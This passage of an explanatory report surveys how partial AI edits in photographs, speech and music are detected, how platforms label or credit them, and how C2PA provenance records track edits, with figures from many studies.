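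Comparisons between generators are often less careful. In the tests by Pandolfini and colleagues, the best detector had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 for four older tools but only 0.41 to 0.45 for Firefly and FLUX.1. But the older tools' edits covered 56% of the picture on average, while those by Firefly and FLUX.1 covered only 5.5%. The older tools' edits came from BR-Gen, a collection that *Zooming In on Fakes* (2025) introduced to cover large areas such as sky, ground and walls as well as objects. Edits by the newer tools may well be harder to detect, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to size.

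Edits that make sense in the scene are also harder to locate than odd ones. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) pairs a plausible edit with an odd edit of the same photograph. Both kinds changed the pixels inside the edited region by almost the same amount on average, and plausible edits were still harder to locate among 14,511 pairs whose edited regions were closely matched in size. Localisers may therefore rely partly on things that look out of place, which a careful forger would avoid.

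Instruction-based editors make the altered region even harder to find. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) contains 231,000 pictures from four such editors, and existing localisers did much worse on these than on older kinds of forgery. Localisers trained on one editor's output also did poorly on output from the others.

### Resizing, compression and upscaling

A photograph on social media has usually been processed again since the edit. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes four typical stages: format conversion, resizing, enhancement and JPEG compression. JPEG works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and detectors can mistake the edges of these blocks for signs of forgery. The processing also differs between platforms. In tests with 60,000 images, *TrueFake* (2025) found that Facebook varied its JPEG quality setting between 61 and 92 depending on the image, while X left images of up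 to 768 × 768 pixels unchanged.

Processing by social media platforms often makes detectors moderately worse at locating tampered regions. *From Passive Perception to Active Memory* (2025) reports that Mesorch's F1 score for this task fell from 0.70 to 0.67 after Facebook's processing and to 0.58 after WeChat's. The loss varies between detectors. After WeChat's processing, SparseViT's score fell from 0.56 to 0.37, but PIM's fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. Resizing alone may have very little effect. In *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026), halving the size of a picture lowered the detector's F1 by less than one percentage point, though its scores were only 29% to 49% before resizing.

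AI upscaling makes edits much harder to detect. Mareen and colleagues enlarged spliced pictures fourfold with an AI upscaler, Real-ESRGAN, then shrank them back to their original size. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07, and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Enlarging and shrinking the pictures without AI lowered CAT-Net's F1 only to 0.73. The upscaler redraws fine detail throughout the picture, much as an autoencoder does, so someone who only wants a sharper copy can accidentally erase the evidence of an earlier edit.

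### The arrest photograph

The White House's version of a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong showed her in tears. Journalists had an unusually good test for a detector because they also had the original, which Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem had posted. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, The New York Times ran both versions through a detector from Resemble.AI, which classified Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. A useful detector has to classify both kinds of image correctly, and *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on such pairs of edits and originals from real cases.

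Google's tool was less consistent. In The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), reporters asked the Gemini chatbot to check the picture for a SynthID watermark. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it. On the second check, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the picture authentic and described the weeping woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, on a third check, it answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

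Google could not reproduce the first result. The Intercept had no independent way to read the watermark, so it couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real mark. The problem may lie in the chatbot rather than the watermark. In July, Schenk reported in *Warning* (2026), for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that Gemini had also contradicted its earlier SynthID result for a video file.

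The original photograph was more convincing than any of these tools, because anyone could compare the two versions and see changes such as the tears and the darker skin that EFF noted. Armstrong's lawyer, who was present at the arrest, also said that she had not been crying. If Noem had not posted the original, reporters would have had to rely on his account, the detectors' conflicting answers and the video of the arrest that Armstrong released the next day (Fortune, 2026).

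## How short a synthetic passage can be found in recorded speech?

Detectors can find a single synthetic word in a recording, but usually only if they were trained on fakes made in a similar way. They make many mistakes, even on longer passages, when their training didn't cover the editing tool used.

A partial fake is a real recording in which someone has replaced a few words with a synthetic clone of the speaker's voice. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I won the election" changed to "I stole the election". The synthetic part is tiny and sits between real words, but it completely changes the meaning. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) presents a collection of such edits in six languages. A typical replacement word in the collection lasted 0.235 seconds, and recordings with one replaced word were about 2.5% synthetic.

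### From frames to a verdict

A typical detector works in three steps:

1. A neural network that has already trained on a large amount of speech divides the recording into short frames, often 20 milliseconds (ms) apart, and describes each with a list of numbers.
2. A second network uses these descriptions to score how likely each frame is to be synthetic.
3. The program combines the scores into a verdict on the whole recording, or joins neighbouring high-scoring frames into a suspect passage.

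Averaging the scores can hide a brief insertion. A ten-second recording has 500 frames, and a word of 0.24 seconds covers 12 of them. If genuine frames score 0.1 and synthetic ones 0.9, the average is

(488 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.9) / 500 = 0.119,

which is barely above the 0.1 of an untouched recording.

Taking the highest score instead would catch the word, but a single bad frame would be enough to cause a false alarm. If each genuine frame independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the detector would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39% of genuine ten-second recordings and 95% of one-minute ones. Errors tend to occur together in neighbouring frames, so the real figures would be lower, but a longer recording still gives more chances for error. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) treats false alarms as a fundamental difficulty, because every detector will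 label some genuine speech as fake.

Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine items wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Perfect detection gives 0% and guessing gives 50%. The items can be whole recordings or single frames, and EERs for one are not comparable with EERs for the other.

A detector's training data matters more than whether it averages its frame scores or uses the most extreme one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, trained a detector on wholly real and wholly synthetic recordings. Its EER was 0.8% on such recordings but 14.2% on partial fakes. Training the same design on partial fakes reduced its EER on them to 0.6%. Among older detectors also trained on partial fakes, one that averaged had an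 EER of 6.3%, and one that used the most suspicious frame had 7.7%. Averaging can work because a network can learn to give suspicious frames extreme scores.

### Shorter frames, more errors

The PartialSpoof collection, first released in 2021, contains recordings in which a program swapped stretches of real and synthetic speech by the same speaker, without regard to meaning. *Half-Truth* (2021) introduced a Mandarin collection in which the fake part is only a few words long, and found partial fakes harder to detect than complete ones.

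Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how the EER on PartialSpoof changes with the length of the frame:

| Frame length | EER |
|---|---|
| 20 ms | 12.8% |
| 40 ms | 11.9% |
| 80 ms | 10.9% |
| 160 ms | 9.2% |
| 320 ms | 6.3% |
| 640 ms | 5.2% |
| Whole recording | 0.5% |

A 20 ms frame is shorter than most consonants, so it contains little evidence. Detection is more reliable with longer frames, but it locates synthetic speech less precisely, because a whole frame counts as synthetic if any part of it is. A 640 ms frame could contain two or three words. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.84 for a system that received half a second of sound, about twice the length of a typical replaced word.

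Newer detectors have reduced the errors considerably. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, trained a network to predict the start and end time of each synthetic passage directly instead of classifying frames. On PartialSpoof it found about 94% of the passages, counting a passage as found if the predicted and true passages had an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. Its start and end times were off by about 9 ms on average, and its EER for 20 ms frames was 5.0%.

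Even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms when only a single word is synthetic. In a ten-second recording with 12 synthetic frames, a detector with that error rate would catch about 11 of them but also flag about 24 of the 488 genuine frames, so about two thirds of the flagged frames would be genuine. The problem is much smaller in PartialSpoof because 38% of the test frames are synthetic. *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech* (2025) recommends measures that depend on a chosen threshold, since the EER alone is a poor guide to how a detector would behave in use.

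### Unfamiliar fakes

Luong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaPartialSpoof*, made partial fakes the way a propagandist might. A language model altered sentences from audiobooks, six speech generators voiced the new versions, and a program blended the changed words into the original recordings. The synthetic passages lasted 0.95 seconds on average. A detector trained on PartialSpoof had these EERs for whole recordings:

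| Share of words that are fake | EER |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 22.8% |
| 20–40% | 13.5% |
| 40–60% | 11.1% |
| 60–80% | 12.8% |
| 80–100% | 19.4% |

Mostly synthetic speech with a short real passage was nearly as hard to detect as real speech with a short synthetic passage. Locating the fake words was much harder, with an equal error rate (EER) of 47.5% for 20 ms frames. Xiao and colleagues' newer detector reached 26% on the partial fakes without training on this collection, and under 2% after training on part of it.

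*PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested single-word edits. A chatbot usually changed one word in each transcript, and four AI speech editors generated the new word to fit the sound around it. The researchers then pasted the new word into the original recording. A detector trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 23.7% on these recordings, compared with 2.6% on PartialSpoof itself. A detector trained on PartialEdit had the reverse problem, with EERs of 2.1% on PartialEdit and 23.1% on PartialSpoof. Training on both gave EERs of 3.0% or less on each. So a detector can detect a single-word edit, but it needs to have been trained on that kind of edit. In *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (2026), three existing detectors had EERs of 44% to 50% on single-word swaps, which is close to guessing.

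Published figures for locating the edited words in PartialEdit may be unreliable, because many of the end times recorded for VoiceCraft, one of the four editors, are wrong. Xiao and colleagues compared VoiceCraft's edits with the original recordings and found that the sound after the labelled end of the edit matched the original in only 37% of the files. Training on corrected labels lowered their detector's frame EER from 7.2% to about 1%.

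A deleted word can be harder to spot than a replaced one because there is no new word to find. In *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (2026), two localisers had F1 scores of 94% and 96% on deletions by VoiceCraft, but 75% and 79% on deletions by another editor, SSR-Speech.

Editing a recording may rebuild the whole file, as with inpainted photographs, because many speech editors use a neural codec, the audio counterpart of an image autoencoder. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports a company's test of its own detector on PartialEdit. The detector flagged 31% to 37% of the recordings when only the new word was synthetic, and 100% when the whole file had passed through the codec. In the second case it evidently reacted to the codec's trace throughout the file, not to the one false word.

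The same trace makes the word harder to locate. Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained a localiser on untouched recordings and pasted-in edits. The localiser had a frame EER of 47% when the rest of the file had also been through the codec. Training with codec-processed human speech labelled as genuine reduced this to 5%, but raised the EER on pasted-in edits from 4% to 11%.

### The synthetic sound or the joins?

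Many detectors rely heavily on the joins between real and synthetic speech. A join often leaves a small jump in the waveform, which spreads energy into frequencies where speech has almost none. Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals*, looked for this energy by measuring the sound level in a nearly silent frequency band. They called a recording spliced if its highest and lowest levels differed by more than a threshold. The test used no training and no evidence about whether any of the speech was synthetic, yet its EER was 6.2% on PartialSpoof and 7.4% on the Half-Truth collection.

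They then trained four detectors on PartialSpoof and tested them on recordings with the lowest frequencies, where the joins were most visible, filtered out. Two detectors did almost as well as on unfiltered recordings. The equal error rate of the third rose from 2% to 27%, and that of the fourth from 0.6% to 43%. Both recovered much of their accuracy after training on filtered recordings, so the synthetic speech contains usable evidence, but a detector may not learn to use it when the joins are easier to detect.

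Relying on joins also causes errors inside longer passages. Mao, Huang and Qian (2026) found in *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* that a standard localiser often detected where a fake passage began but labelled its middle as genuine. They trained a new one to predict whether each frame was at the start, middle or end of a passage, as well as whether it was fake. They also spliced training recordings together at random, so that a join was no longer a sure sign of a change from real to fake. On LlamaPartialSpoof, the new localiser's frame EER was 37%, compared with 43% for an earlier detector that concentrated on joins, but this is still far too high for practical use.

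A join is also weak evidence of AI. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026) points out that splicing genuine speech leaves joins too. A detector that relies on joins could therefore flag a recording from which a radio producer has only cut a cough, and it might miss a word that an AI editor has blended smoothly into the speech around it.

### Human speech that AI has processed

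AI can change the sound of a recording without changing who spoke or what they said. *What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026) tested Sidon, a model that restores poor recordings, and a program that makes a voice sound breathy or creaky. A detector trained on the voice changes but not on Sidon classified only 12% of restored human recordings as human. Adding restored speech to its training raised this to 88%.

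Enhancing audio sometimes helps detection. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that detectors became more accurate when noisy or compressed files were first run through the commercial tool Adobe Podcast Enhance.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues recommend determining separately whether a person or a machine produced the speech, whether software processed it, and where in the recording it did so. They trained a detector to answer the first two questions. It classified all 2,000 human recordings with altered voice quality as processed, but mislabelled 683 of them as synthetic. Short alterations were much harder to detect. When software altered only 10% of the speech, the equal error rate for detecting processing was 47% to 48%, and even at 50% it was 27% to 28%.

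Dubbing and accent conversion, which the experiment did not cover, show why one verdict is too few:

| Recording | Did the person say these words? | What AI did to the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | Yes | Rebuilt it |
| Accent converted | Yes | Generated a new pronunciation |
| Dubbed in a cloned voice | No, they said the original of the translation | Generated all the speech |
| One word replaced | All but that word | Generated the word, and perhaps rebuilt the rest |

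A journalist checking a quotation mainly needs the middle column and could accept a restored recording. A bank that identifies customers by voice might reasonably reject any generated sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that whether an edit counts as fake depends on disclosure, consent and what the listener relies on, none of which a detector can find in the waveform.

### A watermark for every moment

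A watermark avoids some of these difficulties because the detector looks for a known signal. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, which uses two neural networks trained together. The first adds a faint signal to finished speech where the speech helps to mask it. The second scores every sample, the smallest unit of a digital recording. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that training penalises errors in locating the mark. At 16,000 samples a second, a word lasting 0.235 seconds receives 3,760 scores. The surrounding speech therefore does not dilute the result, as surrounding text does when a whole text is tested. A mark lasting only a few samples would still be too short to recognise reliably.

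If the tool that generated "stole" used AudioSeal, the detector could flag that word and leave the rest of the sentence unflagged. An optional hidden message could also identify the model. The unflagged words could still be synthetic if they came from a generator that adds no watermark. If "stole" came from such a generator, the detector would find nothing. An editing tool might also watermark the entire file it returns, so the speaker's own words would carry the watermark too.

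Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest the reverse arrangement, in which the recording device watermarks genuine speech from the start. A replaced word would then appear as a gap in the watermark. Deleting a word such as "not" would leave no gap, so the watermark would also need to encode the order or timing of the speech. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues note that voice conversion can defeat audio watermarks, so later processing is a risk in both arrangements. A gap could then mean that someone replaced a word or only altered how it sounded.

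## How are songs with some AI-made parts detected and credited?

Detectors recognise fully AI-generated songs very reliably, but they often misjudge songs that combine generated and recorded parts. A generated backing track can lead them to classify the whole song as AI-made, and they often miss a generated voice over real instruments. Credits can be more precise because a record label can declare AI use for each part, but they depend on the label's honesty. Streaming services, charts and awards also apply different thresholds for AI use.

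### Where AI enters a song

AI can write lyrics, or a melody and chords, for people to perform. Services such as Suno and Udio generate whole songs from a prompt, and newer tools produce a single stem to fit an existing recording. Voice conversion keeps the melody and timing of a human performance but replaces the singer's voice with another. Stem separation splits a finished mix back into voice and instruments, and AI mastering adjusts the tone and loudness of the final mix. AI can also replace a long passage of a recording. *Music Inpainting With Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion* (Turland, Moliner and Välimäki, 2026) proposes a method that finds similar passages elsewhere in the same track and uses them to guide the generator.

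The law firm Venable (2026) argues against treating all these tools as one category, since a musician who rejects automatic song generation may still want to remove noise from a rehearsal recording. Many listeners make a similar distinction. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, 45% accepted a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement.

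A detector that analyses only the sound has no chance of finding some of these uses:

| Use of AI | What AI contributes to the recording |
|---|---|
| Lyrics or composition, performed by people | No sound |
| Generated voice or instrument | A complete stem |
| Voice conversion | The sound of the voice, but not its melody or timing |
| Inpainting | All the sound in one passage |
| Stem separation | No new performance, though software rebuilds the sound |
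| Mastering | Changes in tone and loudness throughout |

Some detectors look for signs of AI in a song's lyrics instead. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) note that this approach is less affected by changes to the audio but has limited accuracy.

### The trace of the decoder

Most music generators first produce a compressed version of the music, which a decoder then turns into sound. The decoder works in stages, each of which increases the number of values per second. Suppose a stage receives f values per second and produces k times as many. In effect, it inserts k − 1 zeros after each value and smooths the result. The zeros create copies of the signal's spectrum around every multiple of f, and the smoothing doesn't completely remove these copies. This leaves faint peaks at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new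 rate.

For example, a stage that goes from 8,000 to 48,000 values per second leaves peaks at 0, 8, 16 and 24 kHz. Several stages together leave a more complicated pattern. These peaks stay at the same frequencies even when the song's notes change. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), the peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design, not its training data.

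A simple detector can use this pattern in four steps:

1. It measures the strength of each frequency and averages it over the track.
2. It subtracts a smooth baseline, so that only narrow peaks remain.
3. It keeps the range from 5 to 16 kHz.
4. A classifier compares the remaining peaks with the pattern it learned from AI audio.

Rigaud and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer trained such a detector on real tracks and on copies of them that had passed through the neural codec EnCodec. It caught 99.8% of the copies in the test set and flagged none of the real tracks. A version trained on ten-second excerpts caught 99.7% of the copies and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the real excerpts. With one-second excerpts, the figures were 96.9% and 2.0%.

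But the peaks are easy to move. Speeding up a song by 10% shifts a peak from 8 to 8.8 kHz, away from the frequency the classifier relies on. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors, including a method that Deezer's researchers had published. After changes in pitch or tempo, the Deezer method missed 93.6% of AI tracks.

Dugelay and colleagues solve the problem for changes in speed by using a logarithmic frequency scale. Since log(1.1 × f) = log f + log 1.1, a 10% increase in speed moves every peak the same distance along that scale. Their detector slides the learned pattern along the scale to find the best match, and the position of that match also shows how much someone changed the speed. The detector remained nearly perfect on Suno and Udio songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed.

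Ordinary editing can also make human music look synthetic to a detector. Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, collected 933 YouTube uploads based on 95 songs. They trained a detector to distinguish AI versions from human versions that had been remixed, slowed down or otherwise edited. It mistook 28% of the ten-second clips from edited human versions for AI. On whole uploads, its accuracy averaged 81% across the two classes, but the test included only 97 uploads.

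### A generated stem among real ones

To find out what happens in a mix, Rigaud and colleagues took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They replaced one, both or neither with a codec copy and mixed the two at different volumes. They then ran their whole-track detector on the results. These are the shares of partly synthetic songs that it flagged as AI-generated:

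| Volume change of the synthetic stem | Synthetic vocals, real accompaniment | Real vocals, synthetic accompaniment |
|---|---|---|
| −12 dB | 12% | 97% |
| −6 dB | 31% | 99% |
| None | 55% | 99% |
| +6 dB | 79% | 99% |
| +12 dB | 89% | 100% |

The accompaniment probably affects the detector's result more than the vocals do because it often includes drums and cymbals, which dominate the high frequencies the detector uses. A song with a human singer over a generated backing track would therefore nearly always get the same result as a fully generated song.

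Separating a song into stems and testing each one works badly. When the accompaniment was synthetic and the vocals were real, the detector flagged the separated vocals as AI in 94.7% of songs, evidently because the separation software had spread the decoder's trace over both stems.

Rigaud and colleagues therefore used separation only to estimate how loud each stem was. Their method works on two-second pieces of the song:

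1. A detector scores the full mix.
2. Separation software estimates the ratio of vocal to accompaniment energy in 16 frequency bands.
3. One small neural network combines these numbers into a probability that the vocals are synthetic, and another does the same for the accompaniment.
4. The program averages each probability over the song.

A high AI score probably means the voice is synthetic if the voice dominates the piece. If the voice is barely audible, the accompaniment alone could explain the score. This method reduced the share of real vocals wrongly flagged when the accompaniment was synthetic from 94.7% to 26.2%. The true rate may be higher than 26.2%, because the separation software was trained on the same collection of songs. Rigaud and colleagues recommend giving artists a way to contest a result.

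Results also depend on the instrument. Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026), in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*, built a single model to check any stem. It maps how synthetic the mix appears in each 500 Hz band over time, and compares this map with when and at what frequencies the stem is loud. The model did well on vocals, drums and guitar, but produced more false alarms on piano. It was no better than chance on separated bass, because most of a bass's energy is below 500 Hz, where the trace is hardest to recognise, and separation removes much of the useful sound above that.

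### How much of the sound is synthetic?

Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, measure the AI share of a song by its acoustic energy:

AI energy ratio = energy of the AI stems / energy of all the stems.

A stem's energy is proportional to the square of its average amplitude. If an AI-generated voice has twice the amplitude of a recorded guitar, the voice accounts for 2² / (2² + 1²) = 80% of their combined energy, although AI made only one of the two stems.

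An ordinary whole-track detector is a poor guide to the share of a song's energy that comes from AI stems. Its typical score stayed at or below about 0.1 until that share reached half, so a song could be 40% synthetic and still be scored as human-made. A model with almost the same design, trained to estimate the share directly, was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. However, it tended to estimate 5% to 10% for mixes with no AI stems, so an estimate of 8% may mean that a song has no AI-made parts.

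All three studies of mixed stems made their "AI" stems by passing human performances through a codec, instead of using stems from Suno or Udio. The "AI" vocals were therefore real singing. This let the researchers compare otherwise identical songs, but it also means that the detectors were responding to the processing and not to an artificial performance. Image detectors can similarly react to the trace an autoencoder leaves in a real photograph.

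### Remixes and mastering

Liu and colleagues tested a more entangled mix. They gave human songs to a music generator, along with editing instructions based on comments from 31 professional musicians, and it produced 30-second remixes. They also altered fully AI-generated tracks in ways that are common in mastering and distribution. These are the shares that four of the detectors missed:

| Detector | AI remixes of human songs | AI tracks after equalisation | AI tracks after loudness adjustment | AI tracks after MP3 compression |
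|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| AST | 5% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Deezer's published method | 37% | 6% | 5% | 12% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 40% | 42% | 42% | 64% |

ResNet18+Spec looks best here, but a detector can miss few AI-made tracks simply because it flags too many tracks overall. On 8,672 human tracks uploaded to another archive before 2010, it correctly recognised fewer than 60% as human, compared with 80% for AST and 94% for Deezer's method. A platform that used ResNet18+Spec would catch the remixes but could also wrongly accuse many musicians of using AI.

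Changes in tone and loudness alone had little effect on the better detectors' performance. A mastered song with one AI-generated stem could be harder to detect, because the engineer may have adjusted that stem separately before mastering. Neither Rigaud and colleagues nor Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues tested this.

### Deezer's tag

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The figure was just over 20,000 a day, or 18% of uploads, when the company introduced its AI tag in June 2025, according to *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* (Jaime.Deezer, 2025). It had passed 50,000 a day, or 34%, by November 2025 (Deezer, 2025). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up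 to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

Deezer's tag marks albums that include fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026. The tag's stated scope doesn't include songs that combine a generated voice with a real band, although 80% of the people in the 2026 survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music too.

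Deezer says on its page *AI music detector* that the detector misses 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly tags fewer than 1 in 10,000 authentic songs. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and as many human ones, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly tag fewer than 9 human ones. Those are very good results for telling AI songs from human ones, but they don't show how the detector handles songs that are partly both. If Deezer's live system behaves like the detector in the stem experiment, it will tag many songs with a human singer and a generated backing track as fully AI-generated.

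### Credits for each part

A credit can cover uses that leave no trace in the sound, such as AI-written lyrics. Record companies and distributors usually send this information to streaming services in a standard message with each release. DDEX, a standards organisation founded in 2006, maintains the format. The messages can now also indicate how much AI went into a recording, though DDEX says only "at, for now, a very simple level".

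The distributor LabelGrid's *XML reference* explains the fields in version 4.3.2 of the format. Each field is set to None, Partly or All. A supplier can set one for the track, the cover image and each credited contributor. A song could therefore list a human producer marked None and an unnamed vocalist marked All.

The values for whole tracks and albums are much cruder. LabelGrid's form lets a supplier choose between "minor AI assistance only" and AI-generated portions, but both become Partly in the message. A track receives the higher of its recording and composition values. An album receives the highest value among its tracks and artwork, so an album by human musicians with a fully AI-generated cover is marked All.

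Streaming services use declarations of AI use differently. Spotify's AI credits cover five categories: vocals, instrumentation, composition, post-production and lyrics. Interspace Music's *AI Disclosure Just Became a Delivery Field* reports that the credits have appeared in the Song Credits panel of Spotify's mobile app since 16 April 2026. They are voluntary, so a song without them may still contain AI vocals. Sound Credit, a company that sells crediting software, says Spotify has promised not to rank songs lower because of a disclosure.

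Apple Music requires labels and distributors to disclose when AI generated a "material portion" of a recording, composition, artwork or music video, according to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*.

In July 2026, eight music organisations proposed two simpler labels. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines a track as "AI-Generated" if AI made all or the primary portion of the recording's creative elements. An "AI-Assisted" track may have some AI-made expressive elements, but people must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Smithsonian magazine's *AI music is already here* gives a generated lead vocal as an example of "AI-Generated", so a song with one would get that label even if the songwriter wrote the lyrics and played the guitar herself.

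### Different lines

Some organisations go further and exclude songs. Bandcamp, an online shop for independent music, announced in January 2026 that it would ban music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. That month, Sweden's official chart excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min", a hit by an artist called Jacub, under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has required since 2023 that there be meaningful human authorship in the part of the work that the award is for, such as the performance or the songwriting.

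| Organisation | Which songs the rule covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated | Tag, no recommendations |
| Spotify | Any with declared AI use | Credit for each element |
| Apple Music | AI generated a material portion | Supplier must disclose it |
| IFPI and partners | AI made some or most expressive elements of the recording | One of two voluntary labels |
| Bandcamp | AI made all or a substantial part | Ban |
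| Sweden's chart | Mainly AI-generated | Exclusion |
| Recording Academy | No meaningful human authorship in the relevant part | Not eligible for that award |

People can disagree about what counts as "material", "substantial" or "mainly", since the rules don't define these words with percentages. The rules also differ in which parts of a song they cover. Suppose a human band records a song that AI composed. The IFPI labels don't cover composition or lyrics, so the track needs no label under that scheme. Apple's rule requires a disclosure, and LabelGrid's form gives the track the value "All" if AI wrote the entire composition.

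### Three songs under the rules

The Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023) began as a home recording John Lennon made in the 1970s. AI software separated his voice from the piano on the tape, and Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr added new parts. The vocal is Lennon's own singing and was not generated by AI.

"I Run" (2025), by the British dance act HAVEN, is harder to classify. Harrison Walker, one of its producers, said he sang the vocals himself and used AI to transform his voice, which sounded like a woman's in the released version. The poet Telisha Jones writes lyrics for Xania Monet, a virtual singer, and uses Suno to turn them into songs such as "How Was I Supposed to Know?" (2025).

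This is how the rules would probably apply if all three songs came out now:

| Rule | "Now and Then" | "I Run", first version | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's tag | No | No | Yes |
| Spotify's AI credits, if declared | Perhaps post-production | Vocals | Vocals, instrumentation, composition |
| IFPI label | None | Arguable | AI-Generated |
| Bandcamp | Allowed | Arguable | Banned |
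| Grammy for performance | Eligible | Arguable | Not eligible |
| Grammy for songwriting | Eligible | Eligible | Perhaps, for the lyrics |

How to label or credit "I Run" is arguable under three rules because voice conversion combines two sources in one vocal. Walker supplied the melody, timing and words, which supports the "AI-Assisted" label, but AI generated the voice that listeners heard, which supports "AI-Generated". The credit "AI vocals" is accurate but doesn't show whether a person sang the original vocal.

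Rules treat the Monet song differently depending on whether they consider the lyrics or the recording. A Grammy for songwriting could recognise Jones's lyrics, whereas the Deezer tag and the IFPI label cover only the recording. Spotify's credits would describe the song best, because they could list AI credits for the vocals, instrumentation and composition but none for the lyrics.

AI use didn't always determine how the songs fared. "Now and Then" reached number one in Britain and won a Grammy for best rock performance in 2025. The Monet song was far more synthetic than "I Run", yet it topped one of Billboard's American R&B sales charts while "I Run" was missing from the British and American charts. Streaming services had removed "I Run" after receiving takedown notices over its alleged imitation of another artist. HAVEN then rereleased it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon.

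## What do watermarks, file records and platform labels say about an edited photograph?

A file record can list every edit to a photograph and include a small copy of the original, but it usually disappears when someone uploads or screenshots the picture. A watermark is more likely to survive, but it shows little more than that an AI tool was involved, and a small edit may not leave a readable watermark. Platform labels give even less detail, and Instagram now puts its notice about AI edits in a menu that few people are likely to open.

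### From the camera to the finished picture

Suppose a photographer takes a street scene with a camera that supports C2PA, the main standard for provenance records. Leica's M11-P was the first such consumer camera in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Goldman (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones would support the standard too. The photographer then crops the picture, erases a passer-by with a generative tool and pastes in a balloon from another photograph. If every program supports C2PA, the record grows like this:

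1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about the picture and the device that took it.
2. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data. If anyone later changes the image, the hash will no longer match.
3. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is. The whole package is called a manifest.
4. The editing program opens the photograph and starts a new manifest, which lists the original as an "ingredient".
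5. The program adds an action for each edit, calculates a new hash and signs the new manifest.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the assertions as signals that can help a person decide how far to trust a file. For the street scene, the main actions would be these:

| What the photographer does | Action | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the original | opened | The original, as "parent" |
| Crops it | cropped | None |
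| Erases the passer-by | edited | None |
| Pastes in the balloon | placed | The second photograph, as "component" |

Docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, the documentation of a C2PA software library, defines "edited" as a general term for actions that affect the editorial meaning of the content. A picture can have only one parent, and its other sources are components by default. According to documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a project started by Adobe, each ingredient can include a thumbnail and the source file's own manifest. If the balloon added to the street photograph came from an AI generator that writes such records, the finished picture could contain the histories of both.

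A thumbnail of the original could show that a passer-by had been standing there, which no detector could do. That is a drawback if the photographer erased her to protect her privacy. Goldman also reported a broader warning that the standard puts privacy at risk.

A valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete, so a program could leave out an AI edit and still sign correctly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also distinguishes a file's history from whether its content is true. For example, a camera pointed at an AI picture on a screen would produce a valid record of taking a photograph.

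### Three edits, three codes

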